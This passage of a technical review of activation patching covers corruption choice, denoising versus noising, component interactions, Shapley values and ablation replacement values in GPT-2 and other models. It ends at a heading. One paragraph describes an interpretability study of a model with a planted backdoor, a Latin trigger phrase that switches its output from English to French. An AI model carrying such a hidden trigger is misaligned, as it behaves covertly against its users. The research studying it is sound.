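However, the site does not appear for every correct answer. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, sorted GPT-2 XL's completions into exact recall, heuristics (such as guessing a birthplace from the sound of a name), guesswork and generic text. Only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle MLPs at the last subject token, which supports the link between those MLPs and memorized facts. But a roughly equal mix of recall, heuristics and guesswork produced the same peak, so an average trace can suggest a mechanism that most prompts do not share. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of the 1,209 known facts associated with the 2022 study probably relied on heuristics.

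Support for the leading role of MLPs depends on the model. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) extends the finding of an early MLP site beyond English to multilingual models, but reports that both MLPs and attention matter at the late site. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the early MLP site in LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides. The peaks were lower in the diffusion models, even for facts that the models predicted with similar confidence. In the diffusion models, removing MLP outputs identified the same layers as restoring them.

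Qwen is the main exception. Park and Jo found that early attention also contributes in Qwen, and Choe and colleagues, who examined 17 models, concluded that it contributes more than MLPs in Qwen-based ones. But models within a family can also differ. In their knockout experiments, LLaMA 3.1 8B depended mainly on early MLPs and LLaMA 3.2 3B on early attention.

The unit that matters may be smaller than a whole MLP block. Mixture-of-experts models replace each MLP with many alternatives called experts and send each token through a few of them. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, restored such blocks at the last token of the prompt, so their results concern the late site. In one Qwen3 model, a single expert accounted for about half of the selected block's effect. In Mixtral, the expert they selected did worse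 than others active in the same layer, and the effect depended on which pair of experts was in use.

The claim about specific middle layers has held up least well. The first paths in LLaMA 3.1 8B usually end within the first fifth of the network, and most facts have a second path. The layer a trace identifies can also change with the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL to layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but to layers 12 and 20 with two rephrasings. These are a few hand-picked cases, but all three prompts concern the same fact.

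## Choosing the corrupted input

Meng and colleagues corrupted their prompts with random noise, whereas Agarwal swapped one country for another. The choice of corruption determines which components an experiment can find, because patching finds only those that handle the difference between the two inputs.

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that identify the person. It can't find components that only detect a political leader or register that the answer should be a country, because these do the same thing in both runs. To study a different property, researchers have to change a different part of the prompt. For example, patching between "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the ..." tests where the model determines which fact about the Colosseum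 to recall.

### Four ways to corrupt one sentence

The clean IOI sentence is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and the answer is "Mary". Changing only the names gives at least four useful corruptions:

| Change | Names in the corrupted prompt | Answer | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob | Which names the sentence contains |
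| Swapped roles | John and Mary … Mary | John | Who receives the milk, by both name and position |
| Swapped positions | Mary and John … John | Mary | Where each name first appears |
| No repetition | John and Mary … Alice | None | Whether a name occurs twice |

If the corrupted prompt uses new names but still repeats the first one, patching can't reveal a head that signals only that the first name is repeated. A corrupted prompt without the repetition would reveal it.

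Wang and colleagues found that the measured effect of the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, depends heavily on the corrupted input. They ran GPT-2 small on ordinary IOI sentences but replaced these heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. The logit difference was 3.55 without patching. It fell to 2.45 when the altered sentences had new names, to −0.99 when they had swapped positions, and to −3.16 when they had swapped roles. An experimenter who tried only new names would have concluded that the heads play a modest part.

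The results suggest that the heads send two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared. Let $T$ be 1 if the name signal matches the original sentence, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it points to the other name. Let $P$ be 1 or −1 for the original or opposite position. Then, across six combinations,

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31P + 0.99T$$

with an average error of about 7% of the unpatched value. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name.

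Researchers can easily misjudge what a corruption changes. Heimersheim and Nanda give "Mary and John … Mary" as an example of changing the names' positions. Both names do move, but the answer becomes "John" and stays in second place, so the example tests the name rather than the position. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, this combination gave a logit difference of 1.77, compared with −0.99 for a true position swap.

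The corrupted prompt helps define the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that if the corruption replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name. That is a different task from producing the right name.

### Noise compared with replacement

The main alternative to Gaussian noise is symmetric token replacement, which swaps the key tokens for similar ones of equal length. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on several tasks.

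For factual recall, they assembled 145 pairs of prompts with matching lengths and restored MLP outputs at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but replacement produced hardly any. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, depending on how many layers they patched together. Some of the apparent concentration of factual recall in the middle MLPs may therefore depend on the noise. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four, and for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed.

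On IOI, noise and replacement identified different heads, and how much they differed depended on the metric. With logit difference, noise identified the same seven heads as replacement plus one duplicate token head. With probability, noise did not identify a name mover and an S-inhibition head that replacement did. It also identified head 0.10 as harmful to the task, although this head normally helps by attending from the second "John" to the first. Under noise, this attention largely disappeared, perhaps because a head in the first layer reads the noisy embedding directly.

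The methods also gave different results on a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Replacing "45" with "01" revealed four heads that earlier research had found by more elaborate methods. When effects were measured by logit difference, adding noise revealed only two of these four heads. It also flagged as harmful three other heads that replacement did not flag.

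Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than remove information: it may push the model off-distribution and break the mechanism under study. They offer two pieces of evidence from IOI, in both cases corrupting only the second "John":

- **Attention:** On clean prompts, the name movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Replacement preserved this pattern with the two names' roles exchanged. Under noise, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other.
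- **Recovery:** Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean values brought the normalized logit difference to 1.04 under replacement, slightly more than full recovery. Under noise, it reached only 0.49.

The split in attention is weak evidence by itself, because a name mover that works perfectly might also divide its attention if it received no signal about which name to avoid. The recovery test is stronger evidence, because it supplies that signal and the name movers still do not return to normal. Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative.

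A newer experiment on a larger model supports their concern. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a backdoor, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. They corrupted the phrase by replacing its embeddings either with noise or with those of common English words. The noise produced degenerate output, such as repeated characters or fragments of code, in six of ten test cases.

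Kulumba and colleagues then restored the clean state at the last token, one layer at a time. From layer 7 on, the two corruptions gave results within about 3 percentage points of each other. At layer 3, the patch recovered 47% of the effect with English words but only 1% with noise. Heads in layers 4 to 7 still have to read the other trigger positions, and Kulumba and colleagues argue that noise leaves no useful information there. They warn that noise inflates estimates, but here it made the early effect look much smaller. Given this and the arithmetic results, researchers can't discount results from noise by a fixed amount.

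### Which token to corrupt

Even with a good replacement, patching can miss half of a circuit, depending on which token is corrupted. In the IOI sweeps above, Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of "John" and found at most one of the three name movers. They then left that mention alone and corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", either by adding noise or by substituting two unrelated names. Five of the six combinations of corruption method and metric then found all three name movers, but none found any S-inhibition heads.

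The reason may be that the replacement removes "Mary" from the prompt, which might then read "Alice and Bob went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Restoring the S-inhibition heads can signal what the name movers should not attend to, but the name movers have no "Mary" to copy. A name mover's saved output, however, already contains "Mary". When only the second "John" changes, both names remain in the prompt, so a signal about which one to choose is enough to restore the answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several tokens when more than one in a prompt matters.

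### Swapping the symbol or the content of an answer

Answering a multiple-choice question requires finding the right option and naming its letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) used two corruptions to separate these tasks. Suppose a prompt says an object is white and asks for its color, and the options begin with "(A) white" followed by "(B) grey". Moving the symbol gives "(B) white" followed by "(A) grey", while moving the content gives "(A) grey" followed by "(B) white". Both corruptions change the right answer from A to B, but "white" stays first in the list only when the symbol moves.

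At the line break after each option, the researchers patched states from the clean run into the corrupted one. They could match options by content, inserting the clean state for "white" after "white", or by symbol, inserting the clean state for option A after option A. They patched either the full state or only its value along one direction, which a probe had learned to distinguish correct options from incorrect ones. The scores below measure how far the clean answer's logit returned to its clean value, where 1 is full recovery.

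| Patch | Llama-3.2-3B, symbol moved | Llama-3.2-3B, content moved | Qwen3-8B, symbol moved | Qwen3-8B, content moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full state, matched by content | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Full state, matched by symbol | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Correctness direction, matched by content | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Correctness direction, matched by symbol | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

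When Wong and colleagues moved the content, the way they matched full states made a large difference in Llama and a smaller one in the opposite direction in Qwen. They suggest that in Llama, a full state fits badly after an option with different content. If they had moved only the symbol, they would have concluded that the matching hardly matters.

They also infer from the lower two rows that the correctness signal is tied to the symbol. This inference is less certain, because the design may explain much of the contrast. "White" is the correct option in both prompts, so matching by content replaces one "correct" value with another and should change little.

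They also patched a small set of directions that indicate which option the model has selected. With each corruption they used, this had a negligible effect just after the list of options but a large one at the last token before the answer. Together with their probing results, this supports a two-stage account in which the model first selects an option and later finds its letter. They tested only two fairly small models and one prompt format.

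### Designing a pair of prompts

These results suggest a procedure for designing prompt pairs:

1. **Choose one variable and change only that.** In the IOI sentence, this might be the position of a name. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such narrow changes for exploratory work. To confirm a whole circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit supposedly handles, for instance by using three unrelated names.
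2. **Align the tokens.** Each token should have a counterpart at the same position, or the patch will insert a state from the wrong part of the sentence. Wang and colleagues used only names that are a single token long. Software can help: CircuitKIT, the toolkit by Seth and colleagues, can swap a name for another of the same type, and it filters out pairs whose tokens do not align. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) likewise uses the smallest change that removes the relevant cue without altering the prompt's length.
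3. **Check both unpatched runs.** The model should do the task on the clean prompt, and the corruption should change its answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, keeps only pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.5. Such a filter avoids tiny denominators, but the findings then apply only to prompts that pass it. A paraphrase that leaves the answer unchanged is no use for finding a circuit, though it can test whether a circuit survives rewording.
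4. **Repeat the experiment with other corruptions.** Components that appear under only one of them may handle a different variable, or may be a side effect of the corruption.

Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, applied the last step to protein sequence models, which fill in a missing amino acid by using a second copy of the same segment. They corrupted that copy with similar amino acids, dissimilar ones, a random reordering or blanks. Corrupting an unrelated segment at the same distance did much less harm, so the models' errors were not just a reaction to any disturbance. All four corruptions revealed a shared core of components. Similar amino acids gave the smallest circuits, and the other corruptions added more components. For one of the tasks, 83% of the neurons found with similar amino acids were also found with reordering.

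Sometimes no good pair exists, because the key word may have no counterpart of the same length or the property of interest may belong to a whole text. For example, *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) looks for circuits related to how useful a text is for training, and uses Gaussian noise instead of swapping tokens. Zhang and Nanda accept noise as a fallback in such cases. Researchers who use noise can average over several draws, read some of the corrupted outputs, and compare the results with those from token replacement on any prompts that allow both. They can also do without a second input. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score text, can set activations to zero when no contrasting pair is available, but warns that this takes the model off-distribution.

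## Denoising and noising: sufficiency, necessity and combined effects

Activations can be patched in either direction between a pair of prompts, and the same component can rank very differently depending on the direction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried both in GPT-2 small over 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. Restoring name mover head 9.9 in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting the same head in the clean run lowered it by only 0.29, less than corrupting any of eleven other heads.

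### Sufficient to restore, necessary to maintain

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore the behavior, and noising as a test of whether they are necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other, and "sufficient" and "necessary" have narrower meanings here than usual.

In a denoising run, everything outside the patch starts from the corrupted prompt, which usually shares much with the clean one. A head that restores "Mary" is sufficient only because the corrupted run still supplies the sentence's grammar and the expectation of a name. In a noising run, everything outside the patch starts from the clean prompt, so a component is necessary when nothing else in that run makes up for the change. Whether a component is necessary also depends on the inserted value, and therefore on the choice of corrupted prompt.

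Some papers test necessity without a corrupted prompt. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), for example, calls a component necessary if replacing its output with an average nearly eliminates the model's preference for the grammatically correct word.

Denoising a late component can restore the behavior completely even if other components do most of the computation, because the patched activation was computed from clean inputs from every earlier layer. In the extreme case, copying the clean residual stream at the last token after the final layer reproduces the clean prediction exactly, whatever the circuit is. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat a successful denoising patch as evidence of a cross-section of the circuit, meaning a set of points through which all the relevant information passes. The earlier components that produced this information may have no effect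 when restored alone.

### Two components and their interaction

Suppose that components A and B carry the whole difference between two prompts, and that neither feeds into the other. The output is 10 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A and B could combine in at least three ways:

- **OR:** the output is 10 if at least one of them has its clean value.
- **AND:** the output is 10 only if both have their clean values.
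- **Sum:** each clean value adds 5.

Let $E$ be the effect of a patch, which is the fall from 10 under noising or the rise from 0 under denoising. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the two separate effects do not add up to:

$$I(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

| Combination | Direction | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Noising | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
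| OR | Denoising | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| AND | Noising | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| AND | Denoising | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Sum | Noising | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Sum | Denoising | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Noising one component of an OR pair has no effect because the other is still clean, so a sweep that noises one component at a time misses both. A one-at-a-time denoising sweep misses both components of an AND pair, because restoring one leaves the other corrupted. The interaction also changes sign with the patching direction, so a positive value means redundancy under noising but mutual dependence under denoising.

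Philosophers call the OR problem overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the same effect. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers systematically miss such causes because they look for components whose removal changes the output. Backup heads are the usual example in language models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measurements of single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

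Mueller also warns about chains of causes, using an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolling toward a hiker causes the hiker to duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life. But the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, an early component in a network can affect a later one that matters for the output, yet patching the early component may leave the output unchanged.

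### A toy circuit for "Nobel Peace Prize"

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the two directions with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". It has two steps:

1. An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace".
2. A neuron in the next layer detects the mixture of the two embeddings and raises the logit for "Prize".

The corrupted prompts consist of random English words. Noising then finds every part of the circuit, since corrupting either embedding, the head's output or the neuron's output breaks the completion. Denoising one part at a time finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's output gives the neuron "Nobel" mixed with a random word, and restoring the embedding of "Peace" gives it nothing from "Nobel". Restoring the neuron's output works because the neuron had already combined both words in the clean run. Restoring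 the head's output and the embedding of "Peace" together would also work, because these two form an earlier cross-section.

The result for the head depends on the corrupted prompt. If only "Nobel" is replaced with a random word, restoring the head's output is enough, because "Peace" is still in the prompt. If only "Peace" is replaced, patching the head has no effect in either direction, because the head copies "Nobel" in both runs. The head can therefore be sufficient, insufficient or undetectable, although its function is the same in all three experiments.

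### More than two components

For larger sets, the interaction is whatever remains of the joint effect after subtracting the effects and interactions of all smaller subsets. The inclusion-exclusion formula calculates it directly. If $E(S)$ is the effect of patching all the components in $S$ together, with $E(\emptyset) = 0$, the interaction of a set $T$ is

$$I(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|} E(S)$$

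For three components this gives

$$I(A,B,C) = E(A,B,C) - E(A,B) - E(A,C) - E(B,C) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C)$$

Adding up these terms over all the non-empty subsets of a set $C$ gives back the joint effect, where the term for a single component is just its own effect:

$$E(C) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq C} I(T)$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this decomposition for noising. *SPEX* (2025) notes that the terms are called Möbius coefficients or Harsanyi dividends in other fields.

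Suppose any one of three components is enough to keep the output at 10. Noising one or two of them leaves the output unchanged, and noising all three lowers it by 10. The three-way interaction is 10 and every other term is zero, so an experimenter who tested every component and every pair would find no effect. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million non-empty subsets.

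Measured interactions are usually partial. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined early MLP layers in GPT-2 small on the task of completing "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17". They replaced each layer's output with its average over prompts whose starting year ended in 01, and measured the gap between the average logits for later and earlier years. Replacing MLP 1 lowered this gap by 0.374 and replacing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but replacing both lowered it by 1.107. The interaction is

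$$1.107 - 0.374 - 0.517 = 0.216$$

Each layer therefore matters more once the other is missing, but neither is anywhere near a full substitute for the other.

Groups of components can interact too. On IOI, noising the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Noising only the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, so they help when the circuit is intact. But when the circuit heads were already corrupted, noising the other 118 as well raised the logit difference by 1.08. Measuring the effect of these 118 heads in only one condition would therefore give the wrong direction for their effect in the other.

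### Dividing a joint effect with Shapley values

Researchers often want a single score per component even when the effects do not add up. Shapley values provide one by averaging a component's contribution over all the sets to which it could be added. If $v(S)$ is the model's performance when only the components in $S$ are intact, the Shapley value of component $i$ among $n$ components is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

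where $N$ is the full set. The binomial coefficient gives each size of set equal weight. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, justify the formula by its properties. The scores add up to the total, interchangeable components get equal scores, and a component that never makes a difference gets zero. If the performance measure is a sum of several measures, so is the score. No other formula has all these properties.

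The formula requires $2^{n-1}$ comparisons per component, or about $10^{43}$ for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. In practice, researchers estimate the values by removing components one by one in many random orders. For an image classifier with 2,976 filters (units that each detect a visual pattern), Ghorbani and Zou found that plain sampling needed about 100,000 samples. Concentrating the sampling on filters near the cutoff for the top 100 reduced this to under 10,000 for most filters.

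The resulting scores can help find critical parts. In the larger classifier Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters, replacing the outputs of the 20 highest-scoring filters with averages reduced accuracy from 74% to 8%. Doing the same to 20 random filters made no difference.

But Shapley values hide how components work together. In the example above, A and B each score 5 whether they form an OR, an AND or a sum. This is because Shapley values split every interaction equally among its members:

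$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{I(T)}{|T|}$$

*Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the function $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$ to illustrate the problem, with all three inputs equal to 1 and their average values equal to 0. Each input gets a score of 1, even though changing $X_2$ or $X_3$ affects the output twice as much as changing $X_1$.

### Finding AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same three categories to the connections between components, and calls the sum an ADDER gate. A gate consists of a receiving component and the connections that feed it, and its type depends on how the receiver responds to its inputs. Suppose two heads each send the value 1, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into 0. A receiver that computes $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ from their sum $x$ is an AND gate, while one that computes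 $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is an OR gate.

Noising can recover all the connections of AND and ADDER gates but not of OR gates, and denoising can recover all the connections of OR and ADDER gates but not of AND gates. How much of the remaining gate a search finds depends on the algorithm. Chen and colleagues compared three:

- **ACDC** tests connections in turn and permanently removes those that seem unimportant. With noising, it removes connections from an OR gate until only one is left, and the order of the search determines which one survives.
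- **EdgePruning** learns which connections to keep. It also tends to keep one connection per OR gate, but the choice depends on its random starting values.
- **EAP** estimates effects from gradients while all other connections stay intact, so it finds no part of an OR gate.

Running a search with both noising and denoising can distinguish the gates. Chen and colleagues label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections to the same receiver in GPT-2 small on the IOI task and measured how much the output probabilities changed. With AND gates, removing a second connection added little to the effect of removing the first. With OR gates, removing one connection had little effect. With ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. These results support the labels on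 average, though the test partly repeats the criterion used to assign them.

In the circuit that ACDC found for IOI, the gates also matched the functions of the heads they joined. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, such as the duplicate token and previous token heads that feed an induction head. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head.

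The proportions of the gates are less informative because they depend on the algorithm. On GPT-2 small, across IOI and two other tasks, ACDC found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR connections, and EdgePruning also found few AND connections. Chen and colleagues attribute these differences to how each algorithm scores connections. EdgePruning, for example, favors connections with large individual effects, whereas the connections in an AND or OR gate share a single effect.

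The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more than the denoising search, some ADDER connections appear only in the noising results and get the label AND. Chen and colleagues therefore matched the sizes of the two circuits. But if the sizes are exactly equal, the numbers of AND and OR connections must be equal too, because both circuits contain the same shared connections. Some of the balance they report with ACDC may come from matching the sizes.

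### Patching compared with deletion

Noising and denoising both replace one prompt's activation with another's. Researchers also test necessity by deleting a component, which raises a separate problem even without interaction. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that in a simplified model, patching and deletion depend on different quantities.

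In this model, a score determines the answer by its sign, and each component adds its own term to the score. Let $c_i(x)$ be the term that component $i$ adds on input $x$. An experimenter either patches the component from a donor input $d$ into a receiving input $r$, or deletes it on $r$. The changes in the score are

$$\text{patching: } c_i(d) - c_i(r) \qquad\qquad \text{deletion: } -c_i(r)$$

The effect of patching a component depends on how much its contribution differs between the two inputs, while the effect of deleting it depends on its contribution on one of them. Neither quantity limits the other. Suppose two components each contribute 1 to the score on the donor and −0.5 on the receiver, and nothing else contributes. The scores are then 2 and −1. Patching one component raises the receiver's score from −1 to 0.5 and flips the answer. Deleting one raises it only to −0.5, so the answer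 stays the same. Each component is therefore sufficient under patching but not necessary under deletion.

The example is a pure sum, so noising and denoising move the score by the same amount, 1.5. But an experimenter who recorded only whether the answer flipped would mistake it for an OR gate, because patching one component in the opposite direction lowers the donor's score from 2 to 0.5, which doesn't change its answer.

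Khemais tested the prediction on small transformers trained to look up values in short lists. In one of them, patching the output of the first MLP layer restored slightly more than the full effect (a median of 1.04) and flipped the answer in 85% of cases. But when Khemais edited the layer's weights to delete the directions that differed between the two types of prompt, 57% of answers were still correct. So the layer was important for many inputs, but much less necessary than one might conclude from the patch alone.

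*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compared replacing and deleting the same components in pretrained models and found a similar gap. In GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, standard importance scores underestimated the information that early layers carried for factual recall.

### How well gates describe real components

For a single component, the gap between the denoising and noising effects is an interaction between the component and the rest of the model. It measures how much larger the effect of the component's clean value is when everything else is clean too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated this gap for every head in the IOI circuit. (They call the noising effect the natural indirect effect, but under Pearl's definition the natural indirect effect is the denoising effect.) The table shows seven of the 26 heads, with effects measured in logit difference.

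| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Noising minus denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.82 | 0.38 | −0.44 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

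Some of these heads fit the gate picture well. Induction head 5.5 behaves like part of an AND gate, because its signal about the repeated name is useless unless later heads have names to act on. Other heads, such as name mover 9.6, do not fit. Restoring 9.6 improves the result, but so does corrupting it in a clean run, which would not happen if it were part of an AND or OR gate.

Most of the values are intermediate, so labelling a head requires a cutoff. If we apply Chen and colleagues' rule to heads instead of connections, a cutoff of 0.2 makes both 9.9 and 8.10 ADDER components, since each passes the cutoff in both directions. With a cutoff of 0.3, 9.9 becomes an OR component and 8.10 an AND component.

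The effects also varied widely across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than its average, so a head's label may not describe what the head does on a particular sentence.

The choice of corruption can affect how closely denoising and noising agree across a whole model. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names in the IOI prompts, denoising and noising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Head 5.5 had the second-largest noising effect with unrelated names but was not among the top 26 with swapped names.

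A bound on the interaction helps to explain this:

$$|I| \leq \|\delta_M\| \cdot \|\delta_R\| \cdot \kappa$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the difference in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_R$ is the difference in everything that bypasses the component, and $\kappa$ is the maximum curvature of the later computation over the relevant range. Similar prompts keep both differences small. If the later layers respond linearly, the curvature is zero and the two directions agree exactly. This makes some artificial tests of circuit-finding methods too easy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 transformers that the tool Tracr compiled from hand-written programs, and 99 had essentially no interactions.

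Even the sign of an interaction can be misleading. Under noising, AND pairs have negative interactions, and all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head fit this pattern. The eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover have positive interactions, because the negative name mover depends on the S-inhibition head but works against the correct answer. The gate picture would wrongly classify these pairs as redundant. Corrupting head 8.6, for example, reduces the harm that head 10.7 does to the logit difference from 1.25 to 0.62.

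## Replacement values: zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Researchers who delete a component must replace its output with some other value. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. For example, if a component normally outputs values near 10, later layers have never received a zero from it, so they have not learned to treat zero as missing information.

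### Five replacement values

Let $A(x)$ be the component's output on prompt $x$, $M(x)$ the model's normal prediction, and $M(x,a)$ its prediction with that output replaced by $a$. The loss $L$ measures how far $M(x,a)$ is from $M(x)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the task's prompts.

| Ablation | Value inserted on prompt $x$ |
|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X'}[A(X')]$ |
| Resample | $A(X')$, where $X'$ is a random prompt drawn independently of $x$ |
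| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is a corrupted prompt matched to $x$ |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_X[L(M(X,a), M(X))]$ |

Counterfactual ablation is the same as noising. Heimersheim and Nanda call it resample ablation, but in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) use that term only for values from an unrelated prompt. The same paper introduces optimal ablation.

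Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so zero-ablating one is equivalent to removing it, and mean-ablating it is equivalent to replacing it with a fixed bias. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, used this to prune models for a single task, removing up to 82.77% of their parameters.

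To see how the five can differ, suppose that a component's output $a$ is 2, 4, 6 or 8 on four equally common prompts, and that the model's final output is $|a - 5|$. The normal final outputs are then 3, 1, 1 and 3. Let the loss be the squared difference between the ablated and normal final outputs.

| Ablation | Value inserted | Model's output | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5 | 10 |
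| Mean | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Resample | 2, 4, 6 or 8 at random | 3 or 1 | 2 |
| Optimal | 3 or 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Counterfactual (pairs 2 with 4, 6 with 8) | The partner's value | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 4 |
| Counterfactual (pairs 2 with 8, 4 with 6) | The partner's value | 3, 1, 1, 3 | 0 |

Here the mean does worse than a random draw. The component never outputs 5, and inserting 5 gives a final output of 0, which also never occurs normally. The optimal values, 3 and 7, don't occur either, but they lead to an output of 2, which is the best single guess. If the model's output were $a$, the best guess would be the mean. Li and Janson show that this holds for squared loss whenever the later computation is linear in the component's output, but they consider most cases highly nonlinear.

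### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt that later layers would have used. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which can make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one. The inserted information can also conflict with other components' outputs and put later layers into a state that never arose in training.

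Their example is a model with two possible prompts and two answers, which relies entirely on one component to tell the prompts apart. The loss is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they diverge. If the model lost the component's information, a reasonable output would give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other prompt, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. Spoofing can therefore occur even when the inserted value is one the component normally takes.

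Li and Janson want to measure a component's importance by the effect of deletion, with as little spoofing as possible. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all remove all of the component's information about the individual prompt, because the replacement value does not depend on that prompt. Any difference in their losses must therefore come from spoofing. In the example above, spoofing accounts for at least 9 of the 10 points of loss under zero ablation.

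Optimal ablation gives the smallest loss of any such method. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss from inserting the constant $a$:

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X[L(M(X,a), M(X))]$$

1. Consider any method that inserts a value $R$, random or fixed, that is independent of the prompt. Because of this independence, the average loss when $R$ equals $a$ is $g(a)$, so the method's overall loss is $\mathbb{E}[g(R)]$.
2. By definition, $a^*$ minimizes $g$, so $g(a^*) \leq g(a)$ for every $a$. An average of values that are all at least $g(a^*)$ is also at least $g(a^*)$, so $g(a^*) \leq \mathbb{E}[g(R)]$.

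The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, because its replacement depends on the prompt. Its loss can therefore be 0, as in the last row of the table, which is below optimal ablation's loss of 1. In practice, no formula gives $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which may stop short of the true optimum.

### Measurements on IOI

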